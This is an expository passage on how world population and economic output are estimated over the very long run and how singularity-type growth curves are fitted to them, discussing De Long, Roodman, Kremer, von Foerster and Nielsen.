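Changing the price base affects measured world growth because it changes each country's weight in the total. Moving from 1990 to 2011 PPPs lowers China's income in 2011 by 23 percent. If China produced 15 percent of world output and grew at 9 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, world growth would be 3.9 percent. Reducing China's output by 23 percent lowers its share to about 12 percent and world growth to 3.7 percent, which adds almost a year to the doubling time.

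Published series differ by similar amounts. From 1990 to 2010, world income per person grew by 2.1 percent a year in the Maddison figures Roodman uses and by 2.4 percent in Bolt and van Zanden's combined series. Revisions to country data explain part of the gap. From 1820 to 2010, growth averaged about 1.3 percent a year in both series.

Whether growth appears to have accelerated recently can depend on how countries are weighted. When Bolt and van Zanden weight countries by GDP, growth in income per person slows from 3.1 percent a year in the 1960s to 2.9 percent in the 2000s. When they weight by population, it rises from 3.5 to 4.2 percent over the same period, because large, poor countries were catching up. A GWP series weights countries by GDP, so it shows the slowdown.

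Converting a whole series from 1990 dollars to 2011 dollars multiplies every value by the same number, so the growth rates and the scale exponent B stay the same. In the growth equation, only s changes. A new price base changes the shape of growth only when it raises or lowers the values for some countries or periods more than others.

### De Long's million-year series

Newberry found only two serious attempts to estimate world economic growth over the very long run, Maddison's and De Long's. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), De Long multiplied Kremer's population figures by income per person. Maddison's world income estimates started in 1820 at the time, so De Long needed a way to extend them back by about a million years.

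De Long noticed that, between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars, and the fit was close (adjusted R² of 0.84). He interpreted this using Thomas Malthus's theory that people living above subsistence have more surviving children. If the relationship had always held, one could estimate past income from past population growth.

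De Long's income estimate for the year 1000 is an example of this calculation. His table gives an income of about $340 for the earliest dates, when population growth was practically zero. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.09 percent a year in the century before 1000, 0.19 percent in the century after it, and 0.12 percent in the century after that. Roodman worked out that De Long had averaged three neighbouring growth rates. Here the average is 0.13 percent, which at $1,165 per percentage point adds about $154 to the $340 and gives the $494 in De Long's table.

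De Long then adjusted for new goods. Maddison had valued past output at recent prices, which doesn't account for the fact that people in 1800 could not buy a telephone or an antibiotic at any price. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went to kinds of goods that had not existed in 1800. If the other quarter represents the old range, the number of kinds of goods had quadrupled. In some growth models, true output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available, so he multiplied growth in income per person since 1800 by an additional factor of four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary.

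Because De Long held the 1990 level fixed, the adjustment lowers his estimates of income in earlier years. The estimate for 1800 falls from $722 to $195. Income then rises 34-fold between 1800 and 2000 instead of about eightfold, and annual growth is roughly 0.7 percentage points higher. De Long also published a version without the adjustment, which AI Impacts uses. He called it "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures greatly understate growth. A third version includes the adjustment but keeps income constant before 1500.

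Roodman rejects De Long's adjustment because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, by an unknown amount. Applying the adjustment only after 1800 puts all the unmeasured improvement into the period when measured growth was already speeding up. Some of the acceleration in the adjusted data would then come from De Long's choice of starting date.

A deeper problem with the income estimates is that De Long measured the relationship behind them when the world was leaving the Malthusian pattern, then used it to describe the period when that pattern was strongest. In a Malthusian economy, higher income soon leads to more people, who bring income back down. After 1820, income and population both kept rising. Roodman also found that the regression included interpolated values, such as those for 1850 and 1875, which made the evidence look more plentiful than it was.

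Maddison later published estimates for dates before 1820, which allow a comparison with De Long's method. Income per person, in 1990 dollars:

| Year | Maddison (2010 version) | De Long, without the new-goods adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 467 | 404 |
| 1000 | 453 | 494 |
| 1500 | 566 | 512 |

Maddison estimates that income fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, then rose by 25 percent between 1000 and 1500. De Long's method gives a rise of 22 percent in the first period and 4 percent in the second.

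This counts against De Long's method, but less than a failed prediction of measured data would, because Maddison's decline is only $14, far too small to be sure of, and his figures for those dates also rest on thin evidence. The disagreement does show that income estimates for this period depend heavily on the method. An ancient historian writing on the blog *Book and Sword* argues that much historical evidence contradicts De Long's specific assumptions. When De Long reprinted the paper at Equitable Growth in 2014 as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, he noted in his introduction that his own thinking had changed on a number of issues.

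### Roodman's series

Roodman based his alternative series on Maddison's figures. He set income per person at $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For 1 CE, 1000, and most dates from 1500 to 2010, he used Maddison's values with later revisions for western Europe, and he extended the series to 2019 with IMF growth rates. The revised figure for 1500 is $625, about 10 percent above Maddison's.

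Roodman interpolated income between these anchors by assuming that its logarithm moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. When the logarithm of population was halfway between its values at two anchors, so was the logarithm of income. His table gives income for 21 dates from 10,000 BCE to 1400. Two of these figures come from Maddison, Roodman assumed the one for 10,000 BCE, and he interpolated the other 18.

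The method can get short-term changes wrong. Income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. In Roodman's series, world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 only because population fell. Without the new-goods adjustment, De Long's series rises from $331 to $476 over the same century, which is the direction historians would expect for Europe. Roodman acknowledges this weakness, but his method is still the more cautious choice for studying long-run growth because it does not derive income from population growth rates, which are themselves uncertain.

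### Early output is mostly population

From 10,000 BCE to 1500, population in Roodman's series rises about 110-fold and income per person rises by 56 percent. Population accounts for 91 percent of the growth in the logarithm of output over that period, compared with 43 percent between 1820 and 2019.

The interpolation also lets us calculate how closely the output and population series resemble each other. Between two anchors, income is proportional to P^k, where P is population and k is a constant, so output is proportional to P^(1+k). From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population rises 42-fold and income rises 17 percent, so k is about 0.04. If population follows the growth equation with exponent B, output follows the same equation with exponent B/1.04. A population exponent of 0.5 becomes an output exponent of 0.48, and that difference is much too small to detect in data this poor.

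Income accounts for more of the growth in output between 1000 and 1500, almost two-fifths, but that share depends on estimates for just two dates. For the other dates in that period, Roodman's income figures again follow population.

Hanson (2000) argues that if people lived near subsistence until about 1500, reasonable estimates of population give reasonable estimates of world output. He may be right about the level of output, since an error of 20 or 30 percent in income is small compared with a hundredfold rise in population. But output estimated this way adds almost no evidence about the shape of early growth. Fits to population and to GWP may both show acceleration before 1500, but they are mostly fits to the same numbers. If McEvedy and Jones made their population estimates follow a curve they expected, the output estimates follow it too.

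De Long's version depends even more on population. He used population figures twice, first to count people and then to infer their income from the population growth rate. His method therefore raises income whenever population growth speeds up, which creates part of the acceleration in his output series. Output can move very differently from population only in the data after 1500, and especially after 1820.

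### What GDP misses

Modern GDP also has gaps. It measures production that people pay for, so it leaves out most unpaid work at home. It also leaves out what free digital services, such as search engines and online maps, are worth to their users. Advertisers fund these services, and national accountants treat advertising as a cost of selling other products. If readers replace printed encyclopaedias with a free website, measured spending falls even though they have more to read. An AI system that gave away advice people used to pay for would lower measured spending in the same way.

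Changes in product quality also make growth hard to measure. When a price rises, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase reflects a better product and how much is inflation. If they underestimate the improvement, they overstate inflation and understate growth. Completely new products are even harder to account for because they have no earlier price to compare.

Small errors in annual growth rates can compound into large ones. The growth economist Charles Jones notes that measured income per person in the United States is perhaps ten times what it was 125 years earlier. If growth had been one percentage point a year faster than the statistics show, the increase would be more than thirtyfold.

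The effect of these errors on the long-run pattern depends on when they occurred. An unmeasured 1 percent a year would compound to a roughly 20,000-fold rise in income over a thousand years, which is absurd for a period that includes the Middle Ages. If the unmeasured gains are anywhere near that large today, they must have been much smaller in the past, and the standard series understates how far growth has accelerated. A constant error would not explain the slowdown since the 1960s, because it would raise growth in the 1960s and the 2000s by the same amount. Free services and better products could account for the apparent slowdown only if GDP misses more of each year's improvement now than it did in the 1960s.

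## How is a growth curve fitted to a historical series?

Fitting a curve means choosing its constants so that it passes close to the data. No simple growth equation passes through every estimate of world population or output, so a fit also needs an assumption about the gaps between the curve and the data, called errors. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's review *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman complains that most writers on long-run growth leave this assumption out. Without it, every curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because any gap can be counted as error.

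Curve fitting usually assumes that errors average zero, have the same spread at every date, and are independent of one another. Under those conditions, a sensible method is least squares, which chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Historical data break all three conditions to some degree, and the methods below differ mainly in how much accuracy they lose as a result.

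### A straight line through the logarithm

If growth is exponential, the logarithm of the quantity rises along a straight line:

ln y = a + g·t

The procedure is to take the logarithm of every value, plot it against time and fit a line by least squares. The line's slope, g, is the growth rate.

A straight line fits the logarithms of a series poorly when the growth rate rises over time. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5,333 million in 1990. A line joining the logarithms of those two figures rises by 0.06 percent a year and passes through 1.6 billion in 1 CE, nearly ten times Kremer's figure of 170 million. A least-squares line through all the dates would miss by less, but the data would still lie above it at both ends and below it in the middle, which is the pattern superexponential growth produces. Over a few decades this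 curvature is too slight to see, so a good straight-line fit to a short series is weak evidence that growth is exponential.

### Choosing a singularity date

For positive B, the solution of the growth equation can also use the singularity date, t_c:

y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

Taking logarithms gives

ln y = −(1/B)·ln(t_c − t) − (1/B)·ln(s·B)

Once the analyst has picked t_c, the curve is a straight line with slope −1/B when plotted on log-log axes against the years remaining until t_c. Roodman thinks von Foerster and his colleagues probably worked this way in 1960, setting t_c somewhat informally at Friday 13 November 2026 and then fitting the line by ordinary least squares.

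The weakness of choosing the singularity date in advance is that the choice partly determines B. Kremer's table gives a world population of 170 million in 1 CE and 3,019 million in 1960. A curve through those two points has B = 1.19 if the singularity falls in November 2026, 1.09 if it falls in 2050 and 0.94 if it falls in 2100. An analyst can estimate the date from the data too, but the last few observations then strongly influence it.

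Log-log axes also stretch the recent past. If time is counted back from 2050, the 69 years from 1950 to 2019 take up two-thirds as much of the time axis as the ten thousand years before 1 CE. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses 2050 as its reference date and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. It adds a second graph, of growth rates against size, which looks noisier but doesn't require a reference date.

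### Plotting reciprocals

When B = 1, the reciprocal of the quantity falls along a straight line:

1/y = a − k·t

The curve reaches infinity where the line hits zero, at t = a/k. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) fits the line to Maddison's figures for world output between 1000 and 1955, in billions of 1990 dollars. The fit gives a = 0.01684 and k = 0.000008539, which puts the singularity in 1972. After about 1955 the reciprocals bend upwards, away from the line, because output grew more slowly than the fitted hyperbola.

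The method assumes B = 1. For any other value, y^(−B) is what falls in a straight line, so an analyst would have to try several values of B and see which one straightens the data.

Taking reciprocals also magnifies errors in small values and shrinks errors in large ones. A 20 percent increase in output changes the reciprocal by 0.0017 when output starts at $100 billion, but by 0.00003 when it starts at $5,000 billion. The point for 1 CE lies 77 percent away from Nielsen's curve, and he says more data would be needed to know whether the gap matters. Roodman's series, which uses a smaller population for that date, puts output only 32 percent above the same curve.

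At the other end, large errors can be hard to see on the plot. Nielsen concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of world output, because the reciprocals stay close to one line. His constants imply output of $770 billion in 1820 and $1,981 billion in 1913, a 2.6-fold increase. Roodman's series, which is also based on Maddison's data, has $741 billion and $2,767 billion, a 3.7-fold increase. Yet the 1913 gap is less than 1 percent of the height of the reciprocal plot. The reciprocals do stay close to a line, but this is poor evidence that nothing changed in the nineteenth century.

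### Regressing growth on size

The three methods so far fit a curve to size over time. Kremer instead fitted the growth rate to size, which removes the date from the problem. For each date in his table, he took the population p and the average growth rate g until the next date, and fitted

g = c + K·p^B

Kremer began with B fixed at 1. If growth were exponential, K would be zero and c would be the growth rate. If growth were hyperbolic, c would be zero and K positive. He then let B vary, using nonlinear least squares. For any trial value of B, ordinary least squares gives the best c and K, so one can try many values of B and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Kremer warned that the quality of the fit changed little over a range of B values, so his estimates of B are uncertain.

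With c set to zero, two intervals are enough to calculate B by hand. The growth equation says that g₁ = s·y₁^B and g₂ = s·y₂^B. Dividing one by the other removes s, and taking logarithms gives

B = ln(g₂/g₁) / ln(y₂/y₁)

Kremer has 170 million people in 1 CE, 265 million in 1000, 900 million in 1800 and 1,625 million in 1900.

- Growth from 1 to 1000 averaged ln(265/170)/999, or 0.0444 percent a year.
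- Growth from 1800 to 1900 averaged ln(1,625/900)/100, or 0.591 percent a year.
- The growth rate rose 13.3-fold while the starting population rose 5.29-fold, so B = ln(13.3)/ln(5.29) = 2.59/1.67 = 1.55.

Applying HYDE's margin for 1 CE, 75 percent either way, to Kremer's 170 million, and leaving his other three figures alone, gives:

| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Change from Kremer's figure | Growth from 1 to 1000 (percent a year) | B |
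|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5 | 75% lower | 0.183 | 0.38 |
| 136 | 20% lower | 0.067 | 1.15 |
| 170 | none | 0.044 | 1.55 |
| 204 | 20% higher | 0.026 | 2.10 |
| 265 | 56% higher | 0 | undefined |

A 20 percent change, which is small for a figure this old, raises B from just above hyperbolic to more than 2. The choice of intervals matters even more. Comparing growth from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE with growth from 1 to 1600 gives a B of 0.18, because the growth rate only doubled while population rose more than fortyfold. Two intervals are too few to estimate B reliably, but a full regression averages many such comparisons and has the same weaknesses.

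### Errors in the starting level

An error in one population figure enters the regression twice, in the population at that date and in the growth rate that follows. A figure that is too high makes that growth rate too low, and vice versa. This flattens the estimated relationship between population and growth, so Kremer argued that independent errors bias the results against his model.

That holds on average over many dates, but a single error can raise or lower B. In the table above, overstating the population in 1 CE raises B, because it lowers the calculated growth in the early interval and makes the later speed-up look larger. Overstating the population in 1800 by 10 percent lowers B from 1.55 to 1.37.

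Kremer was more concerned that the people who built the data might have had a growth curve in mind. He reasoned that if McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by assuming exponential growth, this would also bias the data against his finding of acceleration. He may be right about points inside a gap, but the same reasoning does not apply to the anchor points on either side, since a low figure for 1 CE lowers the estimated growth rate before that date and raises it afterwards.

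Roodman tested how his estimate of B would change if the old figures shared an error in the same direction. Using HYDE's percentages as a guide, he lowered all his output figures, cutting the oldest by 63 percent and the most recent by about 1 percent, and then raised them all on the same pattern. The estimate fell from 0.55 to 0.49 with the lowered figures and rose to 0.62 with the raised ones. This result is reassuring if historians have systematically overestimated or underestimated the distant past. It is less reassuring about isolated mistakes, because the test moved neighbouring figures together, which hardly changes the growth between them.

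### Uneven gaps, filled gaps and lasting errors

Kremer's first interval lasts 700,000 years and his last ones only ten. Random shocks to growth partly cancel over time, so long intervals measure the underlying growth rate more precisely. If independent shocks typically move growth by one percentage point in a single year, they move the average over ten years by 0.32 points and the average over a thousand years by 0.03. Least squares should therefore give long intervals more weight. Kremer weighted each observation by the square root of its interval's length, after checking that the squared errors were roughly inversely proportional to that length.

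He gave no extra penalty to old data, reasoning that growth before farming was so slow that even a large proportional error in it would be tiny in percentage points. This holds when the regression uses growth rates themselves, but in a calculation that uses their logarithms, like the hand calculation above, the proportional error has its full effect.

Long intervals cause another problem when growth is accelerating, because average growth over the interval is higher than growth at its start. If B = 1 and the population doubles, average growth is 39 percent higher than initial growth. Kremer ran one regression on evenly spaced data, which removed the distortion from uneven spacing but introduced this one. It used ten periods of 200 years and a last one from 1800 to 1990. For the last period, it paired the 1800 population of 900 million with average growth of 0.94 percent a year, although growth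 over the first fifty years of that period was only 0.58 percent. In this regression, each extra billion people was associated with 1.11 percentage points of extra growth, about twice as much as in his other regressions.

Interpolated values make a fitted curve look more precise than the evidence justifies. Suppose historians have evidence that a population was 100 million in one year and 200 million a thousand years later. The evidence supports one growth rate, 0.07 percent a year. If someone fills in a value for every century at that rate, a regression will treat the ten identical growth rates as separate observations, and its margin of error will be much too small. Roodman declined to use HYDE's population figures partly for this reason. Hanson fitted his curves to 54 points from a version of De Long's output series. That series and Roodman's own have the same problem, since both include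 many calculated incomes.

Errors can also persist from one date to the next. When a plague cuts the population, later generations are smaller too, so a curve fitted to population over time will overestimate it for centuries. Growth regressions handle this better because they predict each period's growth from the population actually reached. But growth itself can stay above or below the curve for several periods in a row. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures this, is about 2 when successive errors are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more positively correlated. In Kremer's weighted regression on the full series it is 0.84, which implies a correlation of about 0.58 between neighbouring errors. With that correlation, 37 errors give an average about as precisely as ten independent ones. Kremer thought the relationship might have changed around 200 BCE, and the statistic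 rises to 1.73 when he uses only the periods from then to the 1960s.

### Pieces and sums of exponentials

An analyst can fit several exponential curves instead of one accelerating curve. The simplest version splits the series at a break date and fits a separate straight line to the logarithms of the data on each side. To estimate the break date, the analyst tries every candidate and keeps the one that gives the smallest total squared error.

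A Chow test checks whether fitting a series separately before and after a given date reduces the errors by more than chance would. Its usual threshold applies only if the analyst chose the date beforehand. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm at each date, twenty independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 5 percent. Kremer makes the same point about the apparent break in 200 BCE. The result also depends on where the series ends. He found no break in 1800 using all the data, but could find one if he stopped in 1960.

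A sum of exponentials avoids sharp breaks:

y(t) = A₁·e^(g₁·t) + A₂·e^(g₂·t) + ...

Hanson fitted a sum of four exponential terms to the logarithms of world output by least squares. Each term has its own starting size and growth rate. If an old sector of size 100 grows at 0.1 percent a year and a new one of size 1 grows at 2 percent, total growth starts at 0.12 percent a year. After about 240 years the two sectors are equal and total growth has reached 1.05 percent. It then approaches 2 percent.

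The flexibility comes at a price. One of Hanson's four terms had no obvious historical meaning and seemed to be there only to make one transition gradual. He then replaced the plain sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the ordinary sum. A very large a makes the switch to the faster term almost instant, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Three terms joined this way had as many constants as the four-term sum and a squared error 8.5 percent smaller.

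Roodman objects that such sums, read literally, imply that the growth process behind each later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but too small to notice.

### A random growth process

Kremer treated each error as something added to a growth rate afterwards. Roodman calls this internally inconsistent, because a shock to a growing population also changes its later growth.

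When B = 1, a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Without shocks, a population of 100 million that grows by 10 percent in five years reaches 110 million, then grows by 11 percent over the next five years to 122.1 million. If a shock adds ten percentage points to growth in the first five years, the population reaches 120 million, then grows by 12 percent to 134.4 million. If a shock subtracts ten points instead, the population stays at 100 million, then grows by 10 percent to 110 million. The good shock adds 12.3 million to the final population, and the bad one removes 12.1 million. If growth were 10 percent at every size, each shock would change the final population by 11 million.

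If a model has simple, symmetrical errors over five years, its errors over ten years will be larger and slightly lopsided. Kremer's method assumes simple errors over intervals of five, ten and a thousand years, and these assumptions cannot all be true. The lopsidedness builds up over long periods, so the method can understate the chance of very fast growth. Kremer mentioned in a footnote that an explicitly random model would bring complications of this kind.

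Roodman instead lets the shocks arrive continuously. At each moment in his model, the economy grows at a rate that depends on its size, plus a small random push, which changes its size and so its later growth. If world history were run many times from the same starting point, a plague or a change of climate would delay an invention by a thousand years in some runs. After a century the runs would have spread out, and the model gives a probability distribution for output at that date. To fit the model, he calculates how probable each historical observation was, given the one before it. Multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole series, and maximum likelihood estimation chooses the constants that make it as large as possible.

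In symbols, the model is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first part is the growth equation with an added rate δ that does not depend on size. A negative δ represents decay, such as people forgetting knowledge. In the second part, dW is a step in a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. With this random term, Y^(−B) follows a process that mathematicians had already solved and that finance researchers use, so Roodman can calculate the probabilities from a formula instead of simulating them.

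The convenient form ties the size of the shocks to B. As a percentage of output, the shocks grow in proportion to Y^(B/2), so larger economies have larger percentage shocks. With Roodman's preferred estimates, the random term alone would typically move world output at its 2019 size by about 10 percent a year. In his annual figures from 2000 to 2019, growth stayed between −0.7 and 5.8 percent. He acknowledges that the restriction may distort the model's estimate of how random history has been, and for recent decades that estimate seems far too high.

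Roodman compared his maximum likelihood method with Kremer's on thousands of artificial histories with a true B of 0.552 and observations spaced like the real ones. Estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were too high by 0.019 on average. Those from maximum likelihood had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Roodman's own model generated the histories, so his method was bound to do better, as he acknowledges, and the comparison measures the improvement if that model is true.

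He gave less weight to old data using HYDE's uncertainty percentages. Each observation has the weight

1/(1 + 2h²)

where h is the uncertainty as a fraction. The 2 is there because a change between two dates contains the measurement error of both. The weight is 0.33 for 10,000 BCE, where h is 1, then 0.47 for 1 CE, 0.89 for 1700 and almost exactly 1 today. Roodman calls the theory behind this rough, and it assumes that errors at neighbouring dates are independent. The discount is also mild. A figure that could be wrong by 100 percent still counts for a third as much as a modern one, although there are few such figures.

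This model can in principle handle any spacing of data. Roodman preferred to use only every tenth year after 1950, because annual output includes booms and slumps that soon reverse, while the model treats every shock as permanent. With all the annual figures included, his estimate of B falls from 0.55 to 0.43.

### Comparing models

A curve with more constants nearly always fits better, even when the extra ones describe only noise. Statisticians correct for this with a penalty. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

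BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of constants, n the number of observations and L the likelihood. A lower score is better. A commenter on Garfinkel's review explains that such penalties reflect how a flexible model spreads its initial probability over many possible curves, so each curve starts with less.

Hanson's four exponentials need eight constants, while a hyperbola with a free exponent needs three. With 54 points, the penalty for the extra five constants is 5 × ln(54), or about 20. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 percent for the exponentials and 10 percent for the best hyperbola. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, that improvement in fit would count for about 185 on the same scale, so the penalty would barely matter.

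The errors were not independent, though. Hanson describes the main errors as swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, and some of the 54 points were calculated from others. The comparison is also biased against a hyperbolic process with lasting shocks, which would drift away from any smooth curve even if the growth equation were exactly right. A fair comparison would include the same kind of random shocks in both models.

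A likelihood-ratio test can compare two models when one is a special case of the other. The analyst fits both and doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the models differ by one constant and the simpler one is true, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. Setting s to zero in Roodman's model leaves exponential growth, and for his preferred output series the test gives 61.7. This is strong evidence against a constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE. It does not favour a smooth curve over a series of jumps, because almost any model with acceleration would fit better than a constant rate.

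The test also has to match the question. Garfinkel mostly examines whether B = 1. Roodman replied that rejecting this value does not settle whether history points towards a singularity, since any positive B leads to one. He estimates B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so it is about ten standard errors from both 0 and 1.

A stricter check is to fit a model to early data and see how well it predicts later data. For example, a hyperbola with B = 1 that passes through the 1960 population and reaches infinity in November 2026, von Foerster's date, gives 5.5 billion people for 1990, close to Kremer's figure of 5.3 billion. For 2019 it gives about 26 billion, but the true figure was 7.6 billion. The prediction was still close after thirty years, even though growth had stopped accelerating long before then. In Kremer's table, the growth rate averaged 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s and 1.9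 percent in the 1970s. A graph of growth rate against population would have shown the failure much sooner than a graph of population against time.

Roodman's model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave a probability of about 10 percent that output in 1820 would be as high as the recorded figure. A single result like that is not surprising. He repeated the fit for every date, each time using only earlier observations. Fits for dates before about 1500 often failed because there was too little data. Output was higher than predicted during the first century of industrialisation and lower than predicted after 1960.

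The same idea can test the whole predicted range. For each observation, the analyst finds the percentage of simulated outcomes that lie below it. If the model is right, these percentages should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. If nearly all of them are near 50, the model has too much randomness, and if too many are near 0 or 100, it has too little. The order matters because ten high percentages followed by ten low ones could be evenly spread overall and still show a pattern that the model has missed.

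Roodman's preferred fit passes the test for even spread, with a p-value of 0.49, though he suspects that 35 observations are too few to reveal a failure. The fit fails the test for order, with a p-value of 0.007. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 climb steadily through the predicted range, and those from 1960 onwards fall steadily through it.

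## What have fits to population and output found?

Since 1960, researchers who have fitted the growth equation to long records of world population or output have nearly always found a scale exponent above zero, but the main estimates range from 0.43 to 1.22. The singularity dates range from 1972 to 2175. Some of those dates have passed, so we can see when and why the curves failed.

### The doomsday equation

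In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used 24 estimates of world population, from the start of the Common Era to 1958. Roodman explains the reasoning behind their model. If two separate populations each grow exponentially at 2 percent a year, their total also grows at 2 percent, whether or not the people in them ever meet. But people compete for land and copy one another's inventions, and the number of such contacts depends on the size of the population, so the growth rate should too. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the exponent that best fitted the 24 estimates was about 1, so growth had been close to hyperbolic.

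Head Topics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* reports that the world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, the date when the curve reached infinity. It also reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

Population fell below the curve only in the 1990s. Willms notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it crossed the curve around 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), gives the same year and adds that the equation did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

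That success was partly luck, because the curve started too low and then rose too fast, and for a while the two errors cancelled. The formula gave 2.7 billion people for 1960, when the actual population was about 3.0 billion. If the exponent is taken as exactly 1, the curve's growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, which makes 1.5 percent in 1960 and 3 percent in 1994. Actual growth was faster than the curve's for most of the 1960s and fell below it in about 1974. By then the population was about 17 percent above the curve, and the curve took about twenty years to catch up. Roodman dates the peak in world population growth to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and the rate has since halved.

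*Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) discussed von Foerster's paper in *Science* the following March, and his team replied. According to IBTimes UK, one objection was that the equation ignored practical limits on how quickly people can multiply. The objection is a good one, because a hyperbolic population doubles in half the time left before it becomes infinite. From late 2022, it would have had to double in two years. Even if nobody died, every woman and girl on Earth would have needed to have two children in that time. Von Foerster's team was partly joking about the date, but the limit applies to any population curve of this shape, and it takes effect well before the curve reaches infinity.

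### Kremer's estimate and his isolated regions

Kremer tested the feedback loop between people and ideas. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, and all extra output feeds extra people, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, so B should be 1. Using data from 1 million BCE to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. Another of his regressions gave 1.03.

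The range within two standard errors of 1.22, about 1.0 to 1.44, rules out exponential growth and is just about compatible with hyperbolic growth. The real uncertainty is larger, because neighbouring errors in his growth regressions were correlated and the old population figures share sources. Ending the fit in 1960 also favoured the model, since population growth stopped accelerating within the next decade.

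The singularity in Kremer's model comes partly from the form of its equations, not from the data alone. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee had built a model from almost the same ingredients, in which growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date. Kremer changed the form of the equations, which restored the singularity.

Kremer's other test compared regions that had lost contact. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the connected land of Europe, Asia and Africa. Everyone still lived by hunting and gathering, so Kremer assumed that each region began with a population roughly proportional to its area. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have developed technology faster and supported more people per square kilometre by 1500.

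Larger landmasses were much more densely populated in 1500. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had a few thousand people at most, and Flinders Island had none, because its inhabitants had died out. Technology followed much the same order, from the cities and ironworking of the Old World down to Tasmania's very simple tools.

This is useful evidence because it does not depend on the dates at which world population sped up. It also holds even if the data contain large errors. Kremer's figure for the Americas was about 14 million people, which many historians would now consider too low, but four times that number would still be only 1.5 people per square kilometre.

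Still, Kremer's comparison covers only five regions, and the ranking of Australia and Tasmania by density is unclear. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The geographer Jared Diamond attributes much of Eurasia's lead to its wild species and its east–west layout, which let crops spread through similar climates. Kremer's comparison can't separate that explanation from his own. It is also evidence only that B was positive, and gives little evidence about whether B was 0.5 or 1.

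Fitting a separate growth curve to each region would be a stronger test, but Roodman decided that the data could not support it. McEvedy and Jones give only seven estimates for the Americas before European contact, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that fitting it alone would hardly change the result.

### Hyperbolas fitted to output

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette extended the approach to output in 2001, in *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices*. They fitted curves with a singularity to population, to De Long's output series and to stock market indices, and concluded that the dates of the singularities were compatible with 2052, give or take ten years. They took the singularity to mark a change of regime, not a point at which anything would become infinite, and suggested that the slowdown in population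 growth since about 1970 was the start of this change.

The agreement between population and output is less impressive than it looks, because De Long had calculated early incomes from population growth. Roodman also complains that such studies do not describe their fitting methods precisely and apparently produce no standard errors, so it is hard to know how far to trust the ten-year margin. If a slowdown eighty years early counts as the start of the predicted transition, it is hard to think of an outcome that would count against the prediction.

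Nielsen fitted hyperbolas with B fixed at 1 to Maddison's output figures for several regions as well as for the world.

| Region | Period fitted | Singularity | What happened at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1000–1955 | 1972 | Growth fell below the curve |
| Western Europe | 1500–1900 | 1929 | Growth fell below the curve |
| Eastern Europe | 1000–1890 | 1915 | Growth fell below the curve |
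| Former USSR | 1–1870 | 1897 | Growth fell below the curve |
| Asia | 1000–1950 | 2040 | Growth rose above the curve for a time |
| Africa, early | 1–1820 | 2473 | A steeper hyperbola began |
| Africa, late | 1820–1950 | 1972 | Growth fell below the curve |

Nielsen disputes the economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory, which describes a long stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff, around 1750 in the richer regions and 1900 in the poorer ones. Nielsen sees no stagnation or takeoff anywhere, only hyperbolic growth that eventually slowed.

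Nielsen is right that slow growth is not the same as stagnation. A hyperbola looks flat for centuries before it looks steep, so it is easy to see a turning point that isn't there. But his regional results undermine the idea of a single law. Hyperbolas with different singularity dates do not add up to another hyperbola, so if each region followed its own, the reciprocals of the world figures lay only approximately on a straight line. Nielsen also finds that Africa's output changed course around 1820, which he links to colonisation, but that finding rests on figures that Bolt and van Zanden call highly speculative. Before 1820, Maddison's world estimates cover only five dates, too few to distinguish a hyperbola from several other shapes.

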